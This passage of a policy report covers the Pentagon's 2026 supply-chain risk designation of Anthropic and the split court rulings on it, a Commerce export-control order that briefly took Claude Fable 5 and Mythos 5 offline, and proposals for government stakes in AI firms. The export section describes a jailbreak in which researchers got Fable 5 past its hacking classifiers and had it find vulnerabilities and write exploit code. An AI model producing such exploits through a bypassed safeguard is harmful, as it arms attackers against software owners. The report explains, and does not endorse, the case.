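On March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post, Michael signed a four-page memo justifying the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and argued its case in the press. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it covered all of Anthropic's products and services that fell within the rules, not just Claude. The department's chief information officer then gave its offices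 180 days to remove them.

On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

### The argument that a supplier should hold no veto

Officials answer to the president, to Congress and ultimately to voters for how the armed forces fight. The government argued that when a company adds its own limits to the legal ones, it takes over some of the decisions about how they fight without answering to anyone. In a war, uncertainty about whether the company will refuse a use may do as much harm as a refusal, because commanders need to know beforehand whether a tool will work.

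Michael gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also cited the operation of January 3, 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about Claude's role. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that his company had no objection to how the military had used Claude.

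Government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. If buyers cannot fully check a model, they have to trust its maker. The department also denied wanting the two prohibited uses. According to Fox News (2026), its spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

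Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that the military cannot depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Some critics of the designation accept part of this argument. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, agreed that Claude raised real questions about Anthropic's reliability as a vendor, but argued that Hegseth had exceeded the law.

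The argument gives the department good reason to prefer another supplier, and nobody in the lawsuits disputed that it could choose one. It is a much weaker reason to stop a housing regulator from using Claude, or to forbid a defense contractor to use it for unrelated commercial work. Most of the litigation was about those penalties and the supply-chain risk label.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. The one in federal district court in San Francisco challenged the president's order, Hegseth's post and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that applies to the Defense Department. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

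Congress passed § 3252 in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant faults in military computer systems. The statute defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." such a system. Lin held that these words refer to covert acts. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she wrote that a supplier does not become a potential enemy by asking questions or being stubborn about a contract.

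Lin also found little remaining support for the department's technical concerns. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department tests it first. The government offered no contrary evidence and relied instead on the possibility that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, which Lin noted was a risk with any maker of such models.

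To use the Defense Production Act, the government would have had to treat Claude as essential to the country's defense. Lin reasoned that Hegseth could hardly have believed, at the same time, that Anthropic might sabotage Claude. She found the same inconsistency in Michael's email of March 4 and in the government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model, which news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use. She concluded that the official reasons were a pretext.

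The inference counts strongly against the claim that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. It counts less against the department's other complaint, that Anthropic's limits made Claude unreliable, because a product can be indispensable and still unreliable.

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The test was whether Anthropic's public statements had been a substantial reason for the penalties and, if so, whether the government could prove that it would have imposed them anyway. Hegseth's post had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited its conduct in the press. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude had been in place for two years while the department praised the model and expanded its use.

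She found procedural faults as well:

- Anthropic had no chance to respond before it lost its right to compete for federal work, which violated its right to due process under the Fifth Amendment.
- The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.
- Hegseth had to determine that no milder measure would do, and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. He stated the conclusion without giving any explanation.

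Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no power to issue his order. Lin held that the company had cited procurement laws only in passing and had not shown a violation of the separation of powers. Her injunction does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or keep existing contracts.

### The Washington ruling

Hegseth had also used a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company must challenge an action under this law directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). No other court may review the action.

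In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the May 19 hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, 2026).

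The judges split the same way on September 25, when Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion of Claude in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The manipulation must be of a kind that could, for example, "deny" or "disrupt" the product's function.

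The majority read "manipulate" broadly. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes every new version through training and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

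One of those refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin had examined the incident too and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. The majority needed to show only that Anthropic's choices could keep Claude from working as the department intended, not that the company had behaved badly. But every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading almost any developer could qualify as a risk.

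Henderson argued that Congress meant "manipulate" to cover hostile, deceptive acts, as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" do in the same definition. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that officials dislike, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it ever disagreed with the secretary. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

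The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy as free speech but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. It acted only after he refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that rhetoric like Hegseth's "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official acted lawfully. Henderson did not reach the free-speech question because she thought the statute settled the case.

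### Why both rulings stand

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The disputed verb | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Does open insistence on contract terms count? | No | Yes, if the supplier's restrictions can stop the product working |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on the refusal of a contract term |
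| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes, because of the urgency |
| Result | Court set aside the designation and both February orders | Court upheld the exclusion |

The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, which defines supply-chain risk more narrowly than the law the majority was applying. A designation can therefore fail the test in one law and meet the test in the other on the same facts. Neither judgment cancels the other, because Congress sent the two kinds of case to different courts.

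Both courts applied the same First Amendment, so the difference in wording does not explain their disagreement over free speech. But they judged different acts. Lin considered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went far beyond any contract, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain. Lin also made the government prove that it would have acted the same way without Anthropic's speech.

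But the two rulings disagree about why Anthropic lost its place. The majority held that it was because Anthropic refused a contract term. In California, government lawyers had said the department feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the department's contractual rights were. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by signing on February 27. If she was right, the refusal does not fully explain the outcome.

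The combined effect is that the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it. Other federal agencies can buy Claude again, and defense contractors can use it in the rest of their business. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described a similar split after the first rulings in April.

### What other developers accepted

On the evening of February 27, hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the contract reflected them. After criticism, it announced extra contract wording on the surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had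 already accepted the lawful-use standard.

In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" mostly "safety theater". He was writing as a competitor, and in anger. OpenAI's arrangement gives it technical controls that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms, however, would have prohibited the two uses even if the law allowed them. OpenAI has published only parts of its contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much it could refuse in practice. Who won the contract is a separate question from how looser limits affect safety.

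Some employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in both courts, acting in a personal capacity. In California they warned that the penalties would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI can go wrong.

### The effect on Anthropic's business

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company to express concern. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration.

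However, the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic might even have gained from its refusal. In its April order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, the court noted that Amodei had publicly said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected. He had also told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude had risen to second place in the app store.

No figure isolates the effect of the designation, but Anthropic's revenue still grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter. The $200 million agreement, spread evenly over two years, would have brought in about $25 million a quarter, or 0.15 percent of third-quarter revenue. Lin gave little weight to growth after her March injunction because it had blocked the broadest measures. The year's figures also reflect the effect of a separate order in June that took two of the company's models offline.

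The growth suggests that a government cannot do much damage to a frontier developer by no longer buying from it. It is little evidence of what would have happened if Hegseth had been able to enforce his ban on all commercial dealings, which threatened the company's access to cloud computing as well as to customers.

### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. The panel had treated the missing notice as harmless because the department sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused in June to change his decision.

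The D.C. Circuit's own precedents may help Anthropic. On August 18 the court ruled that the Pentagon should have given the Chinese sensor maker Hesai a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company, a decision Lin relied on. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), published on November 20, lists three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, and describes a rehearing as likely. If the court declines to rehear the case, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take it.

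The government has appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit. Both sides had asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Unless a higher court steps in, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain indefinitely, and other suppliers must negotiate their own limits knowing that the secretary can exclude them too.

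## The export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The supply-chain designation kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. In June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the designation in court, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter that led it to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The department acted under export-control law, which officials had never before used to restrict access to an AI model.

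### From release to return, June 9 to July 1

Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. On June 9 Anthropic released a successor in two versions, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as the same model underneath. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that seem to ask for help with hacking.

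Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, or way around those safeguards, and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

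Accounts of June 12 differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

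Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had stalled. On June 26 Lutnick let more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1.

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that could have military uses. Most of its controls are published rules, but the department can also tell a single company privately that a particular export now needs a licence. This notice, called an "is-informed" letter, takes effect immediately. The department has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export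 Controls Directive”* (2026).

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States, because releasing controlled technology to them counts as a "deemed export". American citizens and permanent residents could still use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison, so it cut everyone off. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

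Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used it, according to an export-control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other covers goods that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. That was an odd basis for a rule that also applied to ordinary Canadians, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using it so widely.

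A larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model weights stay on the company's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible reply that a rival could train its own model on the answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule does not cover ordinary software in machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

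Rozenshtein offered the government a better argument. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so working attack code written by a model might qualify. That could justify controlling some of a model's answers, but it would justify banning all of them only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from the rest.

In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give the department power over remote access. Critics of the order take this as a sign that the department lacked that power. The department's own past advice is probably stronger evidence, because judges tend to give little weight to what later legislators thought an existing law meant.

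Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, and no court ruled on it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once the order was gone, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Such lawsuits are hard to win because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

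### How serious was the jailbreak?

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company gave a fuller account on June 30, saying that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit did so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

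Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Officials saw a much more serious problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

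Anthropic's tests are the best public evidence, although the company ran them on its own product. They show that Amazon had obtained only what weaker models could also provide. They do not show how much further the same technique might have gone, which would matter to an official worried about the abilities behind the safeguards. On that point, Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

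The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 further organizations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off after the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. These claims rest on unnamed sources, but they would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use and which was not the subject of Amazon's report.

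The government has never published its evidence. The public knows the wording of the June 12 letter only because journalists obtained copies. Lutnick wrote that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, but he did not explain how or say what Anthropic would have to change. Officials also withheld the list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5 and any technical assessment by CAISI.

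In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk itself, and that such assessments were CAISI's job. He also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but the law does not require their review for an is-informed letter.

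### What Anthropic accepted

Lutnick withdrew the order in return for three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. The company set out the details itself:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model.
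- Before broad release, government partners will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. They can test both the model and its safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint security research with the government.
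- It will work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale takes account of how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

Much of this extended what Anthropic was already doing, since government agencies had been testing its models before release for nearly two years. The larger concession was to operate under the threat of a renewed licence requirement, which Lutnick kept the right to bring back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

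When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored Mythos 5 only to the American organizations approved on June 26. It was still working with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### The executive order's voluntary tests

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can help choose those partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive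 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. This protected companies less than it seemed to, because it limited only what agencies could do under that section and left the Commerce Department's older powers in place. The order also gives companies no rights that they can enforce in court. Anthropic had told officials about Fable 5 several times before the release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it.

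On June 25 two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American developer to hold back a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI first released the model to about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step that should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders (Cybersecurity Dive). The government cleared the wide release in early July, after CAISI tested the model.

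Both companies therefore ended up with an approved list of customers. OpenAI had only received a request, but a request is hard to refuse when the administration making it has just shut down a competitor's best model. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the executive order's path.

Officials finished the scheme in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks but does not clearly define "state of the art." It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. On October 13, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the scheme covered and who had access to it.

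### The order as a safety measure

The shutdown came little more than a day after Jassy's call. No antitrust case or new statute could have worked that fast, and a dangerous tool can do great harm in a week. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocked all of a model's hacking abilities, most people would now praise the letter.

However, the order was poorly matched to the danger. As written, it would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5 while barring security researchers in London. It removed the risk from every user only because Anthropic could not carry it out exactly. It also cut off organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software, most of them for two weeks.

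The public evidence was thin for a decision this large. Anthropic said it received only a verbal account of the problem, which is a poor basis for fixing it. Press reports said officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. They settled for a classifier aimed at one technique. The next developer whose model is jailbroken cannot tell from this case which standard it will have to meet.

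The evidence that the government acted consistently is mixed. Anthropic's long quarrel with the administration made people suspect that the order came from a grudge, and Hegseth publicly celebrated it. But an official had told Axios that the government would review any model at the level of Mythos or above, and the treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later supports what the official said. The bigger inconsistency involves open models, since Kimi K2.7 could do everything in Amazon's report, but Lutnick could not have withdrawn it by letter because it belongs to a Chinese company.

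### Who decides on a release

No statute requires American developers to get government permission before they publish a model, and the executive order disclaims any such duty. But by July, officials were choosing which companies received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The government acquired this power within about two weeks through two letters and a request.

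The episode resembled Chinese regulators' treatment of Ant Group in that officials gave few reasons and the company complied without going to court. But American officials faced more open resistance. A customer sued within eleven days, and security specialists protested under their own names. This pressure may have shortened the shutdown, although Lutnick credited Anthropic's progress. In July, after the order was withdrawn, legislators from both parties questioned Kessler in public.

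Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but said on the day of the shutdown that this power should belong to a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have since proposed bills to grant such powers, including an AI Kill Switch Act in July (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)). Until Congress passes a law, the government's authority depends on a reading of export-control rules that no judge has examined. A developer that wanted to challenge that reading in court would have to keep its model offline or risk prosecution during the case.

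## Proposals for the US government to own part of its AI companies

In June 2026 federal officials were choosing who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the government owned no part of either company. That same month President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were discussing whether it should. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies. The best known are in U.S. Steel, where the government has vetoes but no money at stake, and Intel, where it has almost no say despite having billions of dollars at stake.

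### A veto in U.S. Steel and a silent stake in Intel

Nippon Steel of Japan agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023. President Biden prohibited the sale in January 2025 under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets a president block foreign purchases of American companies on national-security grounds. Trump ordered a new review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), and in June 2025 he approved the sale on condition that U.S. Steel issue a golden share to the government. *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* (Cooley, Carone and Liu, 2025) describes this as apparently the first time CFIUS had required a golden share with no expiry date.

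U.S. Steel needs the written consent of the president, or of someone he names, before it can:

- cut the investments it has promised, which come to nearly $11 billion by 2028;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad;
- transfer production or jobs out of the United States;
- make a large purchase of a competing American business;
- close or idle its American plants before certain dates, which are June 2027 for Granite City in Illinois and June 2035 for the others;
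- make certain decisions about trade, labor and buying materials abroad.

The government also appoints one director. The share pays no dividends, has no other votes and cannot be transferred (Holland & Knight, 2025). US Steel's charter gives the vetoes to Trump himself, or his designee, while he is president, and then to the Treasury and Commerce departments (S&P Global). Any action the company takes without the required consent is void, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'*. In the EU, a government would have to publish its criteria for refusing consent.

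The administration soon used the share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, as R Street noted. In November 2025, Trump gave the vetoes to an under secretary of commerce and the board seat to a Commerce Department lawyer (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025).

U.S. Steel and Nippon could have refused the golden share only by giving up the sale. CFIUS has power only where a foreign investor is involved, so Cooley and colleagues overstated its reach when they warned that it could now "effectively nationalize any U.S. business" with a conceivable link to national or economic security. But AI developers do take money from foreign investors, and a large enough foreign holding could bring a developer before the committee.

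Intel, which needed money, agreed on August 22, 2025 to issue 433.3 million new shares to the government, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. The government paid $20.47 a share, about $4 below that day's closing price. It spent no new money. It used $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips. The administration turned several companies' CHIPS Act awards into shareholdings, according to Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths*.

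The government got no board seat at Intel and no special access to information. It agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. At the end of 2025, when Intel's shares closed at nearly $37, the government's stake was worth about $16 billion.

### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI made the first proposal for AI companies in April 2026, when its paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" suggested a public wealth fund to give every citizen a share in the growth that AI brings. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* cites reports that OpenAI might donate some of its shares to start the fund. It also points out that Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to use the proceeds. Lichtenberg reported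 that Altman had been suggesting a government stake to officials in private for some time.

On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, saying, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." He described voluntary deals but gave no terms. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* reported that officials had discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the government's savings accounts for children, or into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. As of July, the White House had published no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

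On July 2, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company and had proposed that other American AI developers do the same. Reuters could not verify the report, which relied on two unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the other companies would agree, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, so it had good reason to want the administration's goodwill. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement by December 2026.

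Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, would give the US government half of each company it covers through a one-time tax payable only in newly issued shares. The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to separate its AI business from the rest.

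The tax would double the number of shares. To hold a fraction *s* of a company that has *N* shares, a new owner needs *N* × *s* / (1 − *s*) new ones. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* calculates that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury. A 5 percent stake would take only about 5.3. Sanders's bill also taxes later issues, including shares given to staff as pay, so an AI developer that awarded a researcher 1,000 shares would owe the government 1,000 more.

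The president would appoint seven commissioners, from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, to vote the shares. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. They would put as many directors on each company's board as the shares allowed. With half the votes, they could block any resolution that needs a majority but could not pass one on their own. The commission could never sell the shares to make payments and could not use the fund to rescue a failing company.

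Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. At the end of August the Congressional Research Service still listed it as a proposal and noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality if it became law. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

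Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, included nationalization in the discussion draft of a broad AI bill. The draft would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and offer Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over any company.

The remaining plan would apply only if investors abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should then turn both companies into public agencies. They would divide each company in two. Institutions like the national laboratories would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers and charge regulated prices.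 Staff would earn civil-service pay, and those who objected could leave.

Taking over a failed company would solve the compensation problem, since the government would owe only the depressed market price. But a new owner would inherit Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments unless a bankruptcy court released it from them. Civil-service pay would also probably drive away many of the researchers who make the companies worth saving. So far investors have done the opposite of what the plan supposes, paying $93.5 billion for shares in Anthropic three months after the article appeared.

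### What 5 percent would bring

Five percent of Anthropic would be worth $87.5 billion at its first closing price, or a little more than four days of federal spending. Schneier and Nathan Sanders recalled that there was talk of a trillion-dollar valuation for OpenAI when it filed to go public in June. Five percent of that would be $50 billion.

The table divides such stakes among 340 million people. The last column assumes that a fund pays out 5 percent of its value each year, as Bernie Sanders's bill proposes. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a half stake in all the companies the bill covers would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total.

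| Holding | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $7 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $257 | $13 |
| 5% of every company under Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,059 | $103 |
| 50% of every company under Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $1,029 |

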